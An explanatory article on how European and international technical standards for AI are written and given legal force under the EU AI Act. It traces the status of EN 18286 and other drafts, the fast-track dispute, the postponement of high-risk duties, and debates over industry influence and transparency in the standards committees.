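# Mandatory technical standards for AI robustness, transparency and data: who writes them and whether compliance means anything

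## What is a technical standard, and when does it bind an AI developer?

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods for a product, a process or an organisation. Standards cover the dimensions of shipping containers, the flammability of toys and the way laboratories measure noise. The bodies that write them include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) internationally, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe. Over the past decade these organisations have begun to write standards for artificial intelligence, and lawmakers have begun to rely on those standards.

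AI laws tend to state duties in general terms, such as requiring a system to be "robust" or its training data to be "free of errors". A developer, meaning the firm that builds an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, cannot test for these qualities until someone specifies which test to run, on what data, and what result is good enough. In the European Union, which has gone furthest in tying AI law to standards, that job falls mostly to standards bodies.

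### Standards, laws, guidelines and benchmarks

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted "for repeated or continuous application, with which compliance is not compulsory". A technical specification prescribes the characteristics required of a product, process, service or system, such as its level of performance or safety. It can also cover test methods, labelling and procedures for assessing conformity.

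The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also treats standards as voluntary and "technical regulations" as mandatory, according to the *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), a guide from the American National Standards Institute. An authority can penalise a firm for not following a standard only if a law allows it.

In a guideline, an authority explains how it interprets the law. For example, the European Commission has drafted guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, notes that the guidelines are not binding, that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the law, and that the guidelines do not cover how developers of high-risk systems should meet the requirements.

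A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It produces a score but doesn't set how high that score must be before an employer or a hospital may rely on the system. A standard can adopt a benchmark as its test method and add a pass mark, or a procedure for choosing one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but it doesn't specify the metrics or the thresholds.

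### The New Approach

The EU's way of joining law to standards dates from 1985. Before that, the European Community tried to open its internal market by writing detailed technical rules for each type of product into legislation, which was slow. The EU Council's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (1985) stressed the urgent need to deal with technical barriers to trade and endorsed a "new approach". As CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains, legislators would set only "essential requirements", the general duties, chiefly on safety, that a product has to meet. Standards bodies would fill in the detail.

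According to SESEC's *Standards & Legislation in Europe*, an explanatory page from a European standards liaison project in China, legislators were to frame essential requirements preferably in terms of performance or function. This leaves manufacturers free to choose the design. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards* describes the requirements as binding obligations that member states can enforce uniformly and that lawmakers intend to stand alone, without a supporting standard. If no standard exists, the manufacturer must still meet the requirements and has to work out what they mean.

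A "harmonised standard" is a standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. A standards body drafts and adopts the text, and the Commission then checks it against the law. If the text passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step called citation. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a harmonised standard has no legal effects before citation and forms part of EU law only afterwards. Because of this legal status, the Court of Justice concluded in 2024 that the public should have free access to such standards, according to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*.

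A cited standard carries a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption doesn't apply to requirements with no matching clause. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a standard falls short, the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

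In their 2024 position paper *For a standardisation governance act*, the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC count more than 3,600 harmonised standards produced this way over three decades. They consider the system ill-equipped for newer problems such as the risks of AI to consumers.

### The AI Act and the high-risk category

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies this method to AI and sorts systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and below these a class of high-risk uses that carry the strictest product duties. Some other systems must meet disclosure rules, but most systems face no new obligations. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for hiring tools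 now start in December 2027.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, calls one of them the product safety route. It catches AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, where existing EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product for health or safety risks. Some medical devices are an example. The other way in is a list of uses in the Act's Annex III, which spans eight areas:

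- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

An imaginary firm of 30 people sells employers a tool that reads job applications, scores each candidate against the vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. Annex III of the amended AI Act, as published in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The Act exempts listed systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. The firm cannot use that exemption because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring someone's suitability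 for a job from their personal data is profiling.

The firm is the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". It must satisfy Articles 9 to 15, on the system, and Article 17, on the firm's own organisation. The employers who buy the tool are "deployers" and have separate duties.

| Article | Duty, in short | What the firm still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, reduce and keep reviewing risks | When is the remaining risk acceptable? |
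| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible | Representative of which applicants, and measured how? |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Little: an annex lists the contents |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Which events belong in the log? |
| 13 | Give employers the information they need to use the tool properly | Which performance figures, and for which groups? |
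| 14 | Make human oversight possible | What counts as oversight when a recruiter faces 400 ranked names? |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | What level is appropriate for a ranking? |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Which procedures are enough for 30 people? |

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. These cover every row of the table except Article 11, plus conformity assessment.

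It is unclear whether a standard covering Article 17 can carry the presumption. The Act's Article 40 grants it for the requirements in "Section 2" of the high-risk chapter, which ends at Article 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The law firm CMS, in its commentary *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, expects the quality-management standard to bring a presumption for the requirements it covers, once the Commission has cited it. The 2026 amendment supports this reading, since it requires the Commission to request standards that support a presumption under both sections. But the sentence that grants the presumption still names only Section 2 for high-risk systems. Unless a court or the legislator settles the point, a developer would be prudent to treat that standard only as good evidence of compliance.

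### Voluntary on paper

The AI Act does not require the firm to follow a harmonised standard. Suppose CEN and CENELEC have finished a data standard, the Commission has cited it, and the firm is deciding whether to use it.

If the firm follows the standard, it runs the required checks, keeps the results and lists the standard in its technical documentation. If an authority then suspects that the training data under-represent older applicants, for example, the authority has to show that the data violate Article 10.

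If the firm does not follow the harmonised standards, Article 10 still applies, but the firm must show by other means that it complies. It must decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means for the job markets it sells into, and record its answer in two places. Under point 1(e) of the European Commission's *Article 17* page, which carries the amended text, its quality management system must set out how the firm will meet any requirement for which it does not fully apply the standards. Its technical documentation must contain a detailed description of the solutions it adopted, in place of a list of harmonised standards. The firm still does not know whether an authority will agree, and if one disagrees, the firm has no presumption of conformity to rely on.

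Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* describes the manufacturer's choice as withdrawing the product or proving compliance by other, often costly, means. How costly depends a good deal on the type of system. Using the harmonised standards makes the most difference in biometrics. A developer of remote face recognition that has applied them in full may assess its own system. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by a member state. Under the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, that assessor can demand further tests, inspect the training data and, as a last resort, obtain access to the trained model. The ranking firm doesn't need an outside assessor, because the Act has developers of hiring tools assess themselves whether or not they used a standard. For that firm, the pressure to use one comes from the paperwork and the legal risk.

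Firms also have few alternatives to a harmonised standard. Once one is published, national standards bodies must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so a firm cannot rely on that instead. A large company might have the lawyers and researchers to defend its own method, and might even prefer to, but a firm of 30 people probably lacks them. The Act lets small firms scale their quality management to their size, but it does not lower the level of protection they must reach.

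Following the standard does not fully protect a developer either. An authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity, which applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected candidate can still sue under discrimination law. For now, developers also have no data standard to follow. By October 2026 only the quality-management standard had been published, so every developer of a high-risk system had to find its own way to meet the data requirements.

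### Four routes to binding force

A legal presumption is one of four ways a voluntary document can bind a developer. The most direct is a law that prescribes the standard. American states do this when they write the National Electrical Code, which a private association produces, into their building rules. The code then counts as a technical regulation in trade law, and an electrician who departs from it breaks the law even if the wiring is safe. Under a presumption, a developer may depart from the standard and commits an offence only by failing the essential requirement. Common specifications, which the Commission may write itself where suitable standards are missing, fall between the two because a developer who departs from them must justify a solution at least as good.

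Some laws offer a defence, or "safe harbour". Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business that suffers a data breach a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. Unlike a presumption, a defence matters only once somebody has sued and requires the firm to prove that it followed the standard. It therefore gives a business little reason to follow the standard if the business expects never to end up in court.

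The last route needs no legislation on standards. A buyer can write a standard into a contract or a call for tenders, and the EU's standardisation regulation has an article on the use of technical specifications in public procurement. An insurer can require a certificate for cover or for a lower premium. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent asks what a reasonably careful firm would have done, and a published standard is convenient evidence of that, even if the standard is voluntary.

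The ranking firm may well face demands from buyers before it faces any from the regulator. A bank that wants to use the tool could ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI. The Commission has found that standard unsuitable for Article 17 because it differs from the Act in how it understands risk and in its overall objective. The firm's contract with the bank would then bind it to a standard that gives it no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

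## How is an AI standard made, and why are they late?

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard the bank wanted, comes from SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), a committee on artificial intelligence that ISO and IEC set up in 2017. National standards bodies from around the world send experts to it, so its standards cannot follow the law of any one place. The EU needs standards that match the AI Act article by article, so its own committee has had to write many of them from scratch.

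### The committees and how they connect

The European committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC created in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, and experts join through their national standards bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards that exist or are under way, including those of SC 42. It writes its own where EU law or European needs require something different.

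Agreements between the European and international bodies let JTC 21 reuse SC 42's work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt its whole text. For example, the draft European standard on logging relies on the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, and adds what the AI Act requires.

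The European Commission's request for the standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), allows such borrowing only where the international text is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and duties. ISO/IEC 42001 failed partly because of its definition of "risk". The request follows the Act in defining risk as the probability of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm. In ISO's management-system standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives. The possibility that the ranking firm will lose its largest customer is therefore a risk only in the ISO sense, while the possibility that its tool will rank older applicants too low is a risk under the Act even if the firm loses nothing.

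ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, did not receive the request, but CEN and CENELEC must take its work into account where appropriate, notably on cybersecurity, testing procedures and specifications for particular sectors. The engineers' association IEEE also writes AI standards, such as IEEE 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems. But only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce a harmonised standard, so following an IEEE standard gives a developer no presumption of conformity.

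In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, began a pilot project on "zero drafts". NIST collects ideas from outside contributors, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The first topics included the documentation of datasets and models, and methods for testing AI systems. A zero draft has no legal effect, and the receiving committee can rewrite all of it.

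### From request to publication

In Europe, the Commission starts the process with a request, which CEN and CENELEC may decline. It sent the first one for AI in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and replaced it in June 2025 to match the final law. The request lists the ten subjects and sets conditions for the standards. They must use a common set of terms and, where applicable, include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. A standard on robustness can therefore leave out a promising new test that few laboratories have tried.

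Working groups inside JTC 21 write the drafts. One group handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and others cover subjects such as logging and cybersecurity. The experts work by consensus, which in standards bodies means that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial point, even if agreement isn't unanimous.

Once a draft is mature, CEN and CENELEC send it to their national members for a public enquiry. Any interested party can comment through its national body, and each country sets its own dates. Lithuania took comments on the cybersecurity draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a record on the Lithuanian body's website. The working group then deals with the comments, and the national members hold a formal vote. If the text passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it, and members must adopt it unchanged as a national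 standard. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU.

The prefix in a document's number shows its stage. "prEN" marks a draft, "FprEN" a final draft ready for the vote, and "EN" an adopted European standard. None of these labels means that the Commission has cited the document.

### What the Commission checks

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as counsellors. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not draft. The Commission also considers that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content, as long as the text fits the law and CEN and CENELEC followed the proper procedure. Its main leverage is that it can refuse to cite a standard.

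For that decision it plans to use its own staff, mainly in its AI Office, in place of the outside consultants who review many other standards. They work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, it requires that:

- the standard is coherent with EU law and does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably
- the wording is clear and leaves no room for arbitrary choices
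- the tests are reproducible and can show objectively whether a product complies
- the requirements concern the product's design and properties, and not the competence or resources of the firm

Suppose a draft required the ranking firm to "test the ranking for unfair differences between age groups". One tester might compare applicants under and over 40 and find no gap, while another might look at those over 55 and find a large one. Both would have followed the instruction. To pass the checklist, the draft would have to specify how to choose the groups, which measure to use, how to draw the sample and how to report uncertainty, so that a second tester could repeat the work and expect a similar result.

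The draft could do all this and still let the firm set its own threshold. The risk-management draft, prEN 18228, takes that approach. Its scope, published by the German standards body DIN, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Article 9 leaves open when the remaining risk is acceptable, and the draft gives providers a procedure for deciding. Two developers of hiring tools could both follow it and settle on different error rates. That may well satisfy the checklist, because each must set its criteria openly. But an authority that finds the chosen level too lenient could not cite a number in the standard.

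The last item on the list suits toys and machines better than a quality management system, which mostly places demands on the firm. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, the standard for such systems, had clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission cited the finished standard anyway, presumably because the Act itself regulates the developer's organisation in Article 17.

The European Ombudsman examined the Commission's role after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and found no maladministration. In her view, standards get a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. But her inquiry concerned the procedure, and JTC 21 has yet to deliver the product standards, which are harder cases for the checklist.

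### EN 18286, the first to arrive

EN 18286 sets out the quality management procedures that a developer of high-risk systems needs. It is the only AI Act standard that has completed every stage.

The public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, when CEN's *prEN 18286*, the public record of the draft, gave 31 January 2027 as the publication date. National members' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. They announced its publication the same month, about six months ahead of the date in the draft record.

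Several sources make the next step easy to misread. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called EN 18286 the first harmonised European standard for the AI Act, although the Commission had not yet cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said the citation was expected "later in 2026". Digital Policy Alert then recorded that the standard "entered into force" on 14 October, which sounds as though developers must now follow it.

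On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. It announced the decision five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard remains voluntary. A firm that adopted it in July had a finished standard but no presumption of conformity for three months. It is still unclear whether the presumption can extend to Article 17.

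The process took eleven and a half months from enquiry to citation, including about three for the Commission's final step. The drafting before the enquiry took much longer.

### Where the other drafts stand

The other main standards for the Act were all still unpublished in October 2026, but three had at least reached the enquiry. It began on 7 May 2026 for cybersecurity (CEN's *prEN 18282*) and on 28 May for logging (CEN's *prEN 18229-1*), and the risk-management draft also went out in May. In September, Germany opened a further comment period on risk management, with a German translation (DIN's *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

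| Subject | Article | Draft | Latest dated stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry; German comment period ended 11 November 2026 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | Accelerated drafting from October 2025 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Accelerated drafting from October 2025 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency, human oversight | 13, 14 | Outside the May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1 | Unpublished in October 2026 |
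| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Accelerated drafting from October 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Enquiry; Lithuanian comment period ended 14 July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In drafting, September 2025 |

EN 18286 is a rough guide to how long the rest will take. If the risk-management draft needs the same eleven and a half months, the Commission would cite it in about May 2027, counting from the first enquiry, or late August, counting from the German one. Developers of hiring tools would then have three to seven months before the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. This estimate is based on a single case, and a standard on procedures may be easier to agree on than one that has to specify tests.

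The drafts also depend on each other. A developer applying the logging draft needs three other documents: the quality-management standard, the international logging standard and the risk-management draft. None was final when the logging enquiry opened. The logging draft takes its definition of "harm" from the risk-management draft, so a change to one could force a change to the other. In its request, the Commission tells CEN and CENELEC to avoid chains of references, in which a standard refers to a second one that refers to a third.

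The 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, but CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. Unless the work speeds up, as it did for EN 18286, the Commission will have to extend the request or issue another.

### Why the work fell behind

The first request set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The replacement request, dated 23 June 2025, asked for all the standards by 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The committee's secretariat was already working to a different date. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), its presentation to national officials in September 2025, gave the new deadline as August 2026. Only EN 18286 was ready by then.

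The standards are late partly because JTC 21 spent more than a year writing them for a law that did not yet have a final text. The secretariat explained the delay by saying that the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, that agreement among many interests takes time, and that the subject had attracted many experts who were new to drafting standards. These reasons are plausible, but they come from the organisation responsible for the schedule.

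In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft against the checklist. Their main criticisms concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and each standard's structure and scope. To finish the drafts, the committee therefore still had to decide which document should cover which duty, and how precisely.

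JTC 21 has since planned a guide to help with the second problem. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as a report that would explain how the standards relate to one another and to the Act. The report would contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over the fast track

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, took what they called exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry result was positive.

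According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the fast-tracked drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CMS reports that drafters expected the measures to seriously harm standardisation. Supporters thought the plan balanced urgency with openness.

The small group seems the easier measure to defend. A few experienced people can often fix a text faster than a full committee, and everyone else can still comment on the result in the enquiry. But those few people control the wording that others must then argue against.

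Skipping the vote has a more lasting effect. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry will be dealt with in the next version. If a trade union spots a flaw in the bias test for hiring tools, but enough national bodies support the draft anyway, the flawed test goes into the first edition and the Commission has to decide whether to cite it. If the Commission refuses, skipping the vote has saved little time. If it cites the text, developers build their procedures around a test that JTC 21 already intends to revise. CEN and CENELEC can reply that a draft without broad support would fail the enquiry and still face a vote, and that work on the revision will start immediately after publication.

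Members held a formal vote on EN 18286 instead of using the fast track, so we can learn little from its success about whether the fast track works. The plan for the end of 2026 looks unachievable for risk management at least, because the German comment period closed only in November. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to make European standardisation as a whole faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

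### Postponing the law

With the standards late, the EU postponed the high-risk duties. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

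In the recitals, where a law gives its reasons, the European Parliament and Council say that the delayed standards, along with delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment, had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

The argument is strong for developers of remote face recognition. Without cited standards to apply, they would all have needed a notified body, and the national systems for authorising those bodies were also late. Some of these firms might have had no lawful way to sell a new product in August 2026, however good it was. The problem would have been smaller for other developers, such as the ranking firm. It could have assessed its own tool, but it would have had to devise its own tests and perhaps replace them when the standards appeared. Authorities would also have had to judge these tests without a common reference, and those in different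 countries might have disagreed.

Opponents can answer that under the New Approach the essential requirements bind developers with or without a standard, and that developers had known them since 2024. Some of the people harmed by the delay have no role in the standards process, such as job applicants, whom these tools will rank for another 16 months without the Act's safeguards. Applicants can still use discrimination law, but they need evidence, which the Act's logging and documentation duties would help produce. The delay also means that more high-risk systems will be largely exempt after the duties begin, because the Act largely exempts those already on the market at that point until their design changes significantly.

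If late standards delay the law, companies that dislike the law and help draft the standards gain from slow progress. There is no evidence that anyone held up the work for this reason. The final regulation weakens this incentive somewhat. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Trade unions did not expect the proposal to change the committee's work much, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

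Whether the EU needed to postpone also depends on how quickly anyone could have written substitutes for the missing standards. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications, though it said it might issue guidance in the meantime and would reconsider if the standards from CEN and CENELEC proved inadequate. Starting on common specifications earlier might have allowed a shorter delay. But the Commission would have faced the same technical questions as JTC 21 with fewer experts, and its February 2025 review had mainly identified problems in the drafts without producing replacements.

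The case for delay is good where the missing standards would have kept products off the market and weaker for firms that can assess themselves, but the regulation treats both groups alike. It also doesn't guarantee that the delay will be worthwhile, because the duties now start on fixed dates whether or not the standards exist. If the Commission has not cited a data standard by 2 December 2027, the ranking firm will still have to defend its own reading of "sufficiently representative".

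## Whose interests do the committees represent, and who can hold them to account?

If a cited data standard does reach the ranking firm, JTC 21's experts will have decided much of what "sufficiently representative" means. CEN and CENELEC do not publish who employs those experts. Since late 2024, campaigners and the European Commission have argued over who the experts work for and whether a private committee should make such decisions.

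### Two pictures of one committee

In an early 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The group also wants consultants on the committee to declare which clients they represent, since it may otherwise be unclear who is paying them.

The committee's own figures suggest a different balance. In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed experts on their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission has no official statistics of its own. Its reply to the Ombudsman gives no response rate or figure for each group, and only people with a login can open the full results.

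The two accounts can both be true. Someone who works alone and advises a cloud company three days a week could tick "independent" on a questionnaire, while a campaigner would count the same person as an industry consultant. Even if four other groups together make up just over half of the experts, industry could still be the largest single group, because it could account for nearly all the rest.

The questionnaire could also mislead if some groups were more likely to answer it than others. For example, a committee might have 60 experts from companies and consultancies and 40 from elsewhere. If 30 of the 60 and 35 of the 40 replied, people from outside industry would make up 54% of the replies but only 40% of the committee. Uneven response rates could equally overstate industry's share.

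Even a perfect headcount would not measure influence, because some experts can give more time than others. If 45 experts from companies each spent eight hours a week on drafting as part of their jobs, and 55 others managed two hours each, the company experts would put in about three quarters of the hours. Time has probably mattered more since the fast track of October 2025, under which small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reports that the committee's chair then wrote an implementation plan to take account of experts' concerns.

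The questionnaire is therefore weak evidence against the charge of dominance, which is about influence as much as numbers. But outsiders cannot properly check the charge, because committee members' affiliations are not public.

### Why affiliations are not public

JTC 21 keeps its documents on an internal platform that lists each expert under the national standards body that appointed them and shows no other affiliation. An engineer from an American software company who joined through the Irish body would appear only as an Irish appointee.

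Confidentiality rules cover most of the rest. The internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to participating organisations. Their code of conduct commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use information from outside the official minutes, unless those people agree. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the same code as a guarantee of transparency, because it lists transparency among its principles and participants are reminded of it at the start of each meeting.

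The Commission has cited data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding the minutes from the public. Experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies, which earn part of their income by selling standards. That explains why the organisations guard their drafts, but they could publish a list of the experts' employers without losing sales. Data protection is a better reason for withholding names, but the organisations could still publish how many experts each company or ministry sends without naming anyone.

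In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory used the EU's access-to-documents law to ask the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that handles risk and quality management. The Commission replied that the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held nothing that showed affiliations. The campaigners did not ask for a review of that answer. Yet five members of the AI Office unit that supervises the Act have access to JTC 21's folders, and CEN reports that the Commission has permanent access to its draft standards.

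The campaigners want JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws. JTC 21 would have to publish its members' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and balance the interests represented on the committee. The Commission calls the expert-group rules unsuitable. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which an AI developer could not honestly do on a committee writing AI standards, so the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good objection to barring people with an interest, but naming their employers would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

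Outsiders can get some information from JTC 21's website, its LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers that ETUC coordinates. CEN and CENELEC say this goes beyond their usual practice. The newsletter's readers learned, for instance, that the working group on quality management agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October 2025, but not which experts had previously wanted a weaker or stricter text.

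### The groups that the EU pays to take part

The EU tries to correct the imbalance by funding four European organisations under its standardisation regulation, one each to represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting. All four follow JTC 21, some more closely than others.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
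| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all the working groups |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Monitors the work but seems to take little part in technical discussion |
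| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and joins several working groups |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover every subject the organisations work on, not only AI. ETUC receives the least, although employment, which includes hiring tools like the ranking firm's, is one of the Act's high-risk areas. Other civil society organisations also take part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

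A Commission evaluation from June 2025 found that EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs. It also found that they still face difficulties because standards take years to write, participation is expensive, and few people know both the subject and the procedures of standardisation. The organisations also find it hard to contribute to international standards, which matters for AI because JTC 21 borrows from SC 42.

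National representation is another weak point, because national bodies cast the formal votes on a European standard. A consumer group that loses an argument in the working group has to persuade those bodies one by one, and the funded organisations consider participation at national level too fragmented. ANEC and BEUC argue that access does not guarantee effective participation. They say civil society has a marginal role in standardisation and that other participants often disregard its views. They ask for free entry to national committees, more public funding and the right to chair a technical committee.

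JTC 21 does not entirely fit that description. A representative of small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and a trade unionist has chaired the inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023. But a convenor mainly runs meetings and seeks agreement, and cannot impose a text. As a business organisation, SBS may well side with a large cloud company against a stricter bias test, even if it opposes that company on compliance costs.

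### Are these technical decisions?

A perfectly balanced committee would still face the objection that some of its decisions, such as the choice of a bias test, belong to legislators. Suppose 500 younger and 500 older people apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 200 of the younger and 100 of the older applicants hold. A ranking tool that shortlists everyone with the certificate would select 40% of the younger group and 20% of the older one.

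The tool would count as biased on a test that compares shortlisting rates, but not on one that compares qualified applicants' chances in each group. To equalise the rates with the same 300 places, the firm would have to shortlist 150 people from each group, leaving out 50 younger applicants who hold the certificate and letting in 50 older ones who don't. An engineer can calculate either measure, but choosing between them means deciding what employers owe to applicants. The choice is also partly a legal one, because under EU discrimination law a requirement that puts one group at a disadvantage can be lawful if the employer can justify it.

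In January 2024, while the AI Act was still a proposal, ANEC and BEUC pointed out that it required developers to examine their data for possible biases without defining bias, which left standards bodies with wide room to interpret the law. The final Act narrows the duty to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, but it still does not specify how to measure them.

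The two consumer organisations say that standards bodies have neither the democratic legitimacy nor the expertise to settle such matters. They want EU law to forbid harmonised standards from defining ethical values, interpreting fundamental rights or dealing with matters that belong to employers and unions. Their list of exclusions draws on DIN 820-1, a standard in which Germany's national standards body set out the principles of its own work. The concern is older than the AI Act. ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) has a section on "the risk of delegating political decisions".

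Official documents partly support the critics. A recital of the standardisation regulation says that the legal requirements behind a harmonised standard should be precise enough that standards bodies don't misinterpret them, and "sufficiently representative" is hardly that precise. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote in her opening letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and fundamental rights protection, as well as technical choices.

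The Commission replies that turning legal duties into specifications takes highly technical people, many of whom work in industry, and that companies are the main users of the specifications. This argument is convincing for questions of method. Someone who has built hiring tools knows that applicants leave fields blank and that job titles differ between countries, and a bias test written without that knowledge could be useless. The argument is less convincing for deciding how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable, because a lower limit costs developers money.

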